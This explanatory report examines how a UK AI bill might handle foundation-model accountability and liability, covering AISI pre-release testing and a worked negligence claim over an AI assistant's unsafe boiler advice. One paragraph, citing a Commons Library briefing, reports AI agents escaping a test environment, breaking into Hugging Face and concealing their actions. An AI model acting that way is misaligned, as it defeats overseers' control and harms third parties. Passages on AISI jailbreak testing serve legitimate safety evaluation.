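# Accountability and liability for foundation models in a UK AI bill

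## What a foundation model is, and where a UK AI bill stands

The United Kingdom has no statute written for the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and as of early December 2026 the government had not published a bill to create one. Labour promised such a law in its 2024 manifesto and again in that summer's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. The most recent speech, on 13 May 2026, came with 37 full and draft bills, none of them an AI bill, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), have since called for one. Ministers answered the human rights committee on 20 November without committing to a bill, according to the Society for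 Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that countries should agree common principles first. He hopes for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, and a domestic bill has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

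Burnham conceded that governments might need safeguards before that summit. His plan also depends on the United States, where many leading developers are based, but President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). So Parliament may well have to consider a UK bill before it has an international text to copy. Any such bill would have to settle what each company involved in an AI product must do, who checks that it complies, and who pays when the product hurts someone.

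### From training to customer

Many AI systems do one job, such as filtering spam, but a foundation model can do many. A company trains it on a very large amount of text, images and computer code by self-supervision. This means the model learns by predicting missing pieces of the data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labelling every example. The model can then draft a letter, explain a tax form or write software, although nobody built it for any one of those tasks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights defines a foundation model by this generality, and by how easily other firms can build it into their own systems.

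The developer is the company that trains the model and makes it available. It usually keeps the model on its own computers or rented cloud servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. For example, a heating company might buy access, instruct the model to answer as the company's assistant, connect it to the repair manuals and booking system, and put a chat window on its website. The heating company is then the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. One evening, a customer might type that her boiler has gone out and ask what to do.

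The customer has a contract with the heating company but none with the developer, whose name she may never see. The developer knows what data went into the model and which tests it passed, but nothing about her boiler. The heating company knows its boilers and customers but cannot look inside the model. A software firm that specialises in customer service may sit between them. Lawyers use the term "AI supply chain" for everyone involved, from those who train the model to the person it affects. Contracts can shift liability along this chain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risk. This concern applies more to a small heating company than to a bank or a government department, which can bargain over terms.

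Instead of using an API, some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The heating company could run an open-weight model on its own machines, and the developer could not monitor the model or switch it off. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of these models, and that firms based in the United States and China produce most advanced models of either type. A UK law that bound only companies based in Britain would therefore not cover the developers of most advanced models. To cover them, it would have to apply to anyone who supplies a model in the UK, but an open-weight model can arrive without a supplier in the ordinary sense.

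A model can also take actions. If the heating company lets its assistant order parts and book engineers without asking staff each time, the assistant becomes an agent, which is software that makes decisions and acts on them to reach a goal somebody has set.

Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. The group changes as newer models overtake older ones, so a law needs a test for which models belong to it. Legislators elsewhere have based this on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the size of the company or designation by an official. A customer service assistant rarely needs the best model on the market, so a bill that covered only frontier models could leave the woman with the boiler in the same legal position as now.

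### Accountability and liability

An accountability duty is a legal duty to do, show or report something, which a public body can enforce whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in autumn 2026, contains an example. It toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, these organisations would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, and those that break the rules would face heavier fines. A water company that waited a week to report a serious attack could be fined even if its supply was never interrupted, and the money would go to the state.

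Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone for harm. The person harmed has to claim the compensation, in court if necessary. Suppose the heating company's assistant tells the customer to relight the boiler herself when gas has collected, and the flame burns her hands. If she sues for negligence, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the burn. Parliament can make this easier by imposing strict liability, under which she doesn't have to prove carelessness. Either way, she can sue without a regulator acting, and any money the court awards goes to her.

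Parliament can legislate on accountability or liability alone. A bill on accountability alone might require the developer to test its model for dangerous advice, publish the results and report failures. If the developer skipped the tests, a regulator could fine it. An injured customer would still have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence, unless the Act also gave her a right to sue over the breach. A bill on liability alone could make the developer pay for her injury without creating a regulator or requiring tests or reports. Developers would then have a financial reason to be careful, but the law could be enforced only after someone was hurt and had the means to sue.

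*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, got onto the internet, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Hugging Face had grounds for complaint, but if the agents had escaped and touched nothing, nobody would have had a liability claim. Only a reporting duty could then have brought the escape to an authority's attention. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, is considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might deal with such near misses. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), presents this as an idea to discuss with MPs and peers and proposes no clause.

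The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also separates accountability from liability. Its list of ten gaps in UK safeguards has one entry for the lack of mandatory incident reporting and another for weak liability and redress. Labour's original promise covered only accountability. The 2024 King's Speech, quoted in Jones (2026), *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, referred to legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". It offered nothing on compensation, so a government could keep that promise without helping an injured customer.

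### How a promise becomes law

A King's Speech opens each session of Parliament and tells MPs and peers which bills to expect, but it is not binding. The 2024 speech promised AI legislation that never came, and ministers may also bring bills that a speech left out. The 2026 speech includes the usual line, "Other measures will be laid before you." AI had a small place in the 2026 programme. The Regulating for Growth Bill would set up a sandbox, a scheme in which businesses try out products in real conditions under supervision (Society for Computers & Law, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The next speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to a September 2026 commentary on the legal site Mondaq. The business committee wants its AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, so even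 a government that fully accepted the idea might not introduce the bill for a year.

A government bill is introduced by a minister. Each House debates the bill's principle at second reading, then goes through the text in detail and votes on changes. The bill becomes an Act once both Houses have agreed the same wording and the King has given his assent. Most government bills pass because ministers normally command a majority in the Commons and control most of its time. A bill that has not passed by the end of a session usually lapses, though the government can carry it over, as it did with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2026.

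An MP or peer outside the government can introduce a private member's bill. These seldom become law, because ministers can decline to find time for them. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has one that would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines by outcome, as an AI system capable of seriously damaging UK security. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill still forces ministers to state a position and gives supporters a text to argue over.

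A stronger option for peers is to amend a government bill. The government has no majority in the House of Lords, so peers can defeat ministers and add a new clause. The Commons can accept a Lords amendment, reject it or propose an alternative, and the bill then passes between the Houses until they agree, a process known as ping-pong. Arguments over AI and copyright dominated that stage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was not an AI bill. A rule about AI can become law in this way without an AI bill, and ministers can do the same with their own amendments.

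Finally, regulations are the detailed rules that ministers make under powers an Act has already given them. Parliament can usually approve or reject regulations but cannot rewrite them, so they are much quicker to make than a new Act and get far less scrutiny. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had not used this power by mid-October.

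### Who holds the AI brief

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI policy until July 2026, when Burnham broke it up soon after taking office. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, moved to the Cabinet Office, and online safety moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Narayan holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and attends Cabinet. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, who has also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

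It is less clear who would write a bill. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not explicitly assign AI regulation to a department, while Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade press article, places it with the business department. This may matter less than it seems because Narayan holds a joint post.

Existing regulators currently apply their existing laws to AI, each in its own field. Under the previous Conservative government, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) called this a "context-based approach" to regulating the use of AI. At least 13 regulators have some remit over AI. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law, and Ofcom covers online safety. This approach can work. When Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded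 firms that consumer law applies in full to AI products, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to British customers.

Funding and law both limit these regulators. The equality commission's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the human rights committee amounts to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators' legal powers cover the use of AI, so they affect the heating company far more than the developer behind it. Ofcom, the information commissioner and the equality commission also cannot approve or refuse a new AI product before launch.

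AISI evaluates models before release. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October Narayan confirmed that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the institute has no statutory power over developers, who give it access voluntarily, and the minister described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep that access. Mondaq reported that Anthropic had by then decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, which UK law did not require.

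## The frontier AI bill that Labour promised in 2024

If press accounts are correct, Labour's bill would have turned AISI's voluntary access into a legal right. Ministers never published a draft, so outsiders know the bill only from a few vague official sentences and from newspaper reports, which are more precise but describe a text that could still have changed.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Newspapers had expected a named AI bill, but the speech did not include one, and the briefing notes did not explain what companies would have to do, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

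The most detailed statement by a Labour politician dates from February 2024, when the party was still in opposition. Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the election, proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to run safety tests with independent oversight, share the test data, and tell the government if they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability.

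Press reports after the election went further, and by September 2024 they described a bill that would make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, took those reports as its starting point. In June 2025 the Guardian described the original plan as a short, narrowly drafted bill on large language models, the text-producing models behind products such as ChatGPT. It would have required companies to hand their models to AISI for testing. That is a heavier duty than the one in Kyle's code, because a company that shares only its test data still chooses most of the tests.

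### What developers had already agreed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 major companies made the commitments that the bill was meant to make binding. They pledged to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay within those thresholds, and to have a process ready in case a model crossed one. The Tony Blair Institute paper called the pledges sensible but warned that not all of them would convert easily into law. One difficulty is that each company sets its own thresholds, so a law that only enforced the pledges would be strictest on the companies that had promised the most.

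None of these pledges requires a company to give AISI access to a model. Access depends on separate voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The government set up the institute in 2023, around the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its staff, who come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it might escape human control. They also try to jailbreak the model, which means using prompts to get past its safeguards. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in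 AI* (2026). The institute passes its findings to the company. One of the institute's scientists told The Star that companies try to fix the problems and report back.

The access can go deeper than a customer's. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that OpenAI's model broke in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of about 15 hours and at a median cost of $168. The models that OpenAI supplied for this work lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks built into the public versions, so the testers could see what the models could do without them. The National Cyber Security Centre then warned that some British business networks could be vulnerable, and told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis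 from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

No law guarantees the testers enough time or the right version of the model. The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard raised this in July 2026 at a hearing for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), an inquiry by what was then the Business and Trade Committee. He said that AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had only interim results, from a compressed testing period, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not evaluated the models and offered to send the committee fuller results.

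### From white paper to growth bill

The Conservatives had chosen not to pass a new law. Their March 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply. Ministers argued that rigid legislation would hold back a young technology. By February 2024 they accepted that they might eventually need binding measures for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, but they had no plans to introduce any soon.

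Labour had meant to legislate sooner. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, recalled in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that people had expected a draft by the end of 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the new Trump administration, and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. Narayan later attributed the change to AI's growing importance to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, saw the change as narrowing AISI's remit. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that references to algorithmic bias had disappeared from AISI's stated agenda.

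In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle had dropped the short bill in favour of a "comprehensive" one, which would cover copyright as well as safety and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Peers were then fighting the government over AI and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and ministers could answer them by promising the wider bill. The change also tied a fairly simple duty on a few companies to the bitter dispute over copyright.

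The government said it would consult first. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reports that Kyle repeated the commitment to legislate at London Tech Week in June, but no consultation had appeared by September, when Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. In late October Birtwistle told the human rights committee that the consultation had reportedly been delayed until the new year. He also said that the government described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which he thought too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. That scope is hard to reconcile with "comprehensive", and ministers may not have settled what the bill was for. Narayan declined to give MPs a timetable in a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety that December, and Holmes could still find no consultation in March 2026.

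Ministers were losing interest in giving AISI legal powers. Asked about such powers in July 2025, Clark replied in a written answer that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In February 2026 Narayan said he had seen no reason to think that reforming the institute would improve its access (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript). An MP also asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In a written reply on 28 April, Narayan again preferred regulation at the point of use, and described AISI's job as building evidence to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

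The King's Speech 15 days later included the Regulating for Growth Bill but no AI bill. Blair McDougall, then a business minister, told the business committee in July that he expected regulators to use the growth bill's sandboxes heavily for AI. He gave the example of clinical trials in cancer research and also mentioned uncrewed ships, which have no regulatory framework of their own. Ministers had already proposed a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in which regulators would modify particular rules for a supervised trial. In their consultation on it, they asked which rules should never be relaxed, and Narayan said he was thinking foremost of those on human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

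The growth bill is therefore aimed at deployers, such as a hospital or shipping company that wants to try out an AI product. The developer of the underlying model would have no new duty to test the model or show it to anyone.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

In the summer of 2026 ministers could still argue that the voluntary system worked. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. On 8 July Narayan said that, as far as he knew, Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to unreleased models, and no country outside the United States had obtained it through a statute. He argued that the companies, which were not incorporated in Britain and did not train their models there,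 cooperated because they valued the expertise the British state had built up. He called Britain's ability to get the models "very tenuous". He did not rule out putting the arrangement into law at some point, but he wanted anyone proposing it to consider whether the change would put the access at risk.

Less than eight weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the business committee's chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

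Later that month, Politico first reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official told Politico that the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". It is unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1.

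Neither company had broken a British rule, so the British government had no legal response and had to persuade Washington. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models again. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the American reversal, and he credited a summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating again.

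### What a duty to submit to testing would achieve

A statutory duty might have made little difference to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so a duty triggered by release in Britain would not have applied. Parliament could instead apply the duty to training a model anywhere in the world, but then an American company would have to choose between obeying a British statute and a White House request. Britain's strongest sanction would be to keep the company's products off the British market. Kyle had disclaimed any intention to do this in a February 2025 speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, insisting that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

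The duty would be worth having in more ordinary conditions. It would cover companies that had never signed an agreement with AISI and make refusal a breach of the law, with a penalty. Regulations could set how long testers get and whether the company must supply a version without guardrails, which would answer Maynard's complaint about rushed and incomplete tests. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommended leaving such technical details out of the Act because testing methods change quickly.

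After the tests, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. When Maynard put it to Narayan that the government could not stop a release, the minister agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models," and added that it could not stop capable models coming out of China either. In October 2026 OpenAI told MPs that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed far enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. If OpenAI had decided to release it anyway, no British official could have prevented that, and the bill's reported design would not have changed this.

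A power to stop a release would make the system more like the one for medicines, which need approval before they can be sold. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the human rights committee, put that comparison to Narayan in February. He replied that AI was much more like the internet, and that testing before release combined with enforcement afterwards was an appropriate starting point. A veto would also need a legal standard for when a model is safe enough, and the science of testing could not yet provide one when the Tony Blair Institute's group was writing in 2024.

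Without a veto, the usefulness of compulsory testing depends on what people do with the results. The developer may fix the fault, as companies often do now. The National Cyber Security Centre can warn businesses, as it did after Zero Energy. Sector regulators could act on a known weakness if AISI were allowed to tell them about it, and the Tony Blair Institute paper proposed giving AISI a legal mandate to share information with them and the public. The results might also matter in court, because a developer that released a model after AISI had warned it of a particular danger would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, provided the injured person could obtain the warning.

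The same paper argued that AISI should not enforce the duty, because companies trust it as an independent technical body and would be less open with a regulator. It suggested that ministers might hold interim powers until Parliament created a new regulator. It also recommended writing AISI's independence into statute, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body that was supposed to become independent of government and never did.

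### Why the plan left out compensation and deployers

As far as anyone outside government knows, the plan did not cover compensation or deployers. This is largely because its contents came from the Seoul commitments, which concern how developers assess and limit the risks of their own models. Making those commitments binding would have created only accountability duties.

Ministers also believed that existing law dealt with deployers. Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that AI should be regulated at the point of use, where the risk arises and action is most practical. His department told the human rights committee that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". On this view, a frontier bill needed to cover only the top of the supply chain, where a model might endanger the public in ways that no sector regulator was monitoring.

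Narayan told the human rights committee that people who suffer loss or injury through AI can sue in contract or in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. Lord Murray, a Conservative member, asked whether the courts and regulators could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. The minister admitted he worried that automation would help wrongdoers faster than it helped those enforcing the law, and said the government needed to "keep a very close eye" on the question. He did not propose changing liability law.

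The weakness in this reasoning is that many dangers cannot be assigned clearly to either the developer or the deployer. They depend on how a company builds a model into its product and who then uses it, which is why the Tony Blair Institute paper called for even a narrow bill to cover monitoring and incident reporting after release. The paper also pointed out that government funding was uneven. By September 2024 ministers had allocated £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade.

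The heating company from the earlier example is on the poorer side of that divide. AISI's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would not have shown whether the company's assistant gives safe advice about a leaking boiler, and the promised bill would not have required the company to find out.

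## Who would pay today: one claim under present UK law

The promised bill did not cover compensation, so anyone injured by an AI assistant in Britain still depends on law that judges and Parliament made for other purposes. A hypothetical claim in England and Wales shows how far that law would help.

The heating company from the earlier example, here called the retailer, sells and services boilers. It built a website assistant on a foundation model and pays the developer £6,000 a year for access. A customer with an annual service plan types that her eleven-year-old boiler has shut itself down, and the assistant tells her to restart it. When she does, gas that has collected because of a worn valve explodes. Her burns are serious enough for a court to award £80,000, and repairs to her home cost £30,000. The café next door is undamaged but loses £50,000 in takings because builders close the pavement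 for weeks while they make the front wall safe. The retailer had tested the assistant on bookings and refunds but never on gas faults. Its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at one year's fees.

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI, so lawyers rely on the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The Taskforce consulted on a draft in January 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The Taskforce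 concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, was more doubtful a year earlier. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), which makes no proposals, warns of "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system has done.

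### What the customer's contract gives her

The customer's service plan is a contract with the retailer. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the retailer must perform the service with reasonable care and skill, and the contract cannot exclude that duty. Answering questions about a boiler is plausibly part of the service. But reasonable care is also the test in negligence, so the customer would have to prove much the same things in either claim.

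The 2015 Act may give her a stronger claim. Digital content that a consumer pays for, or receives only because she has paid for something else, must be of satisfactory quality, which includes being safe. A trader that supplies unsafe digital content breaks the contract, however careful it was. If only plan holders could use the assistant, her lawyers could argue that it was digital content of this kind. The retailer would reply that a chat window is a service, or that any visitor to the website can use it free, and the argument would fail if the court accepted either reply. The point is unsettled, and a well-advised claimant would plead it alongside negligence.

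The retailer may have warned under the chat window that answers can be wrong. The Act stops a trader from excluding or limiting its liability to a consumer for injury caused by its negligence, so the warning cannot remove her claim for the burns. It might still affect whether a court thinks she should have trusted the answer.

None of this helps her against the developer, because she has no contract with it. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 occasionally lets someone outside a contract enforce a promise in it, but the companies that sign the contract can rule this out, and commonly do. The café has no contract with either company.

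A public body, the Competition and Markets Authority, also enforces consumer law. It acts against misleading statements that may harm consumers' economic interests, according to a case study by the DRCF, a joint forum of UK regulators. A burn does not count as harm to those interests.

### Suing the retailer in negligence

The retailer clearly owes the customer a duty of care, just as it would if a member of staff had typed the advice. *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty whether or not AI helps to read the scan.

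It is less clear that the advice was the retailer's. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence (vicarious liability), but an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. The Taskforce identifies another basis for holding the retailer liable. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a court would probably treat the assistant's statements as the retailer's own, because a business represents that the tools on its website, chatbots included, have its authority. A Canadian tribunal took that approach in 2024, when Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a passenger about fares.

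To prove that the retailer was careless, the customer's lawyers would examine the decisions that allowed the bad answer to reach her. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Anirudh Mandagere (2026), lists the likely questions: which AI the business deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it should have used AI for the task at all. Industry guidance and expert witnesses would help the court judge what was reasonable. The customer should win on this point, because the retailer ran no tests on gas faults, although customers with boilers were bound to ask about them, and a rule that passed every such message to an engineer would have prevented the explosion.

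She must also show that the carelessness caused her injury. Her expert could run the same conversation through the assistant many times, with and without the rule, and the Taskforce expects courts to accept such experiments. The retailer might argue that she smelled gas and pressed the button anyway. If the court agreed, it could reduce her damages for contributory negligence by whatever share it thought just. Courts are less likely to find that kind of fault in a private person than in a business user, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

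A hospital patient would have an easier claim. Hospitals and employers owe some duties that they cannot delegate, so an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it had bought, even if the trust had taken every reasonable step. The trust would then have to recover what it could from the tool's developer. A boiler retailer does not obviously owe such a duty, so the customer has to prove that the retailer itself was careless.

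### Suing the developer in negligence

The developer is probably the richer defendant, but it is harder to hold liable. No English court has settled whether a company that trains a model owes a duty to people who encounter the model in somebody else's product. The Law Commission compares the problem with *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a ginger beer producer could be liable to a woman made ill by a snail in the bottle, although it had never dealt with her. But courts usually consider how close the defendant was to the victim and how much control it had, and these tests are hard to apply to an AI supply chain. For example, the company that prepared the training data may have shaped the system's answers without ever having contact with the person who received them.

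The Taskforce says a foundation model developer may owe a duty of care where a foreseeable use of its model causes foreseeable harm. The developer is unlikely to owe one where nobody could have foreseen the use, or where a company further along the supply chain did not test the model sufficiently. The Taskforce adds that any one use may be hard to foresee when a model has so many.

On the boiler facts, these principles support opposite conclusions. Customer service is one of the most ordinary uses of a language model, so the developer could hardly claim to be surprised by the retailer's assistant. Yet the retailer never tested the assistant on gas faults, which is both the best evidence of the retailer's carelessness and the developer's best defence.

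The developer's updates after release might help the customer's claim. The Taskforce thinks a company in the supply chain is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has pushed out software updates to deal with risks of harm. Lawyers at A&O Shearman found this surprising, since it seems to penalise firms for fixing faults, but they traced it to *Tulip Trading* (2023). The Court of Appeal thought it arguable in that case that the maintainers of cryptocurrency software owed duties to an owner who said that thieves had taken its coins. Developers of foundation models often change them after release, so claimants could make the same argument against many of these developers.

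If the court did find a duty, the customer would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. She could not point to a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour came from training. The Taskforce suggests that courts will look instead at the training data and the tests of the model's outputs, and it refers to *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about trading software. Her claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. In its defence, the developer could produce extensive records of safety tests, and contract terms that told the retailer to check the model for its own purposes.

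Those warnings would count in its favour only if they were good enough. The Taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held the maker of a breast implant liable for not properly warning surgeons that the implant might rupture. A general notice that "outputs may be inaccurate" would be a weak answer if the developer's own tests had shown that the model gave dangerous advice about gas.

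The developer could also argue that the model's learning broke the chain of causation between its own decisions and the injury. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) raised this argument in its response to the draft statement and warned of a "justice gap" if courts accepted it. In the final statement, the Taskforce compares an autonomous system with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually free an adult who was at fault from liability. It thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

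Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* presents this as a general rule that developers face more liability as their systems need less human input. That is too broad for the boiler claim. Slaughter and May's summary places the passage under causation, which helps only a claimant who has already proved duty and carelessness. Mandagere also reads the statement as accepting that some foundation model outputs will inevitably be unforeseeable.

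If a criminal had instead used the model to plan the explosion, the developer would be liable only in rare cases, such as where the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have stopped the misuse. The Taskforce compares a developer of general-purpose AI to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman's lawyers doubt the comparison, because a powerful model could do far more damage than a knife when misused, but they still expect successful claims to be very rare.

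### The café

The café has suffered pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to its property. English negligence law seldom compensates for this. The standard example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), in which contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit it lost on metal it could not process while the power was off.

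The main exception requires a "special relationship", in which the defendant has voluntarily taken responsibility towards the claimant. According to the law firm Bristows's summary of the Taskforce's draft, with AI that will generally mean professional advice or a statement by a chatbot. The café never spoke to the assistant or relied on anything it said, so it has no claim against the retailer or the developer. If the blast had broken its ovens, the café could have claimed for them and for the profit it lost while they were out of use. A court would count only lost profit, which is less than lost takings.

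The result has little to do with AI, because the café would also have gone uncompensated if a human adviser had made the same mistake. None of the AI proposals that follow from the boiler claim would change that rule.

### Can claimants prove fault?

The customer's claim against the retailer supports the Taskforce's confidence in existing law. She only had to show that the retailer had made an untested assistant available to people with gas boilers, and she did not have to explain why the model produced that sentence.

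Her position would be much weaker if the retailer had tested the assistant on two thousand gas questions and it had answered every one safely before failing on hers. The Law Commission works through a similar case, in which a thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant and nobody can find out why. Even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, so foreseeability might be easy to prove. But if the makers had taken all reasonable precautions, they would not have been careless, and the family would get nothing in negligence. In the boiler case, the customer would bear the whole £110,000 loss because, as Freshfields notes, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when nobody is at fault.

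The Law Commission argues that a liability gap needs filling only if it is unsatisfactory in light of the reasons for imposing liability, since people already suffer harm for which nobody is liable. The boiler case contains an unsatisfactory gap. If a human adviser had told a customer with a gas fault to restart the boiler, the retailer would have been liable for that employee's carelessness, however well it had trained its staff. When it replaces the adviser with software, it is liable only if its own decisions were careless. So a retailer that automates the job carefully takes away a right its customers had before, and applying the old rules flexibly does not obviously restore it.

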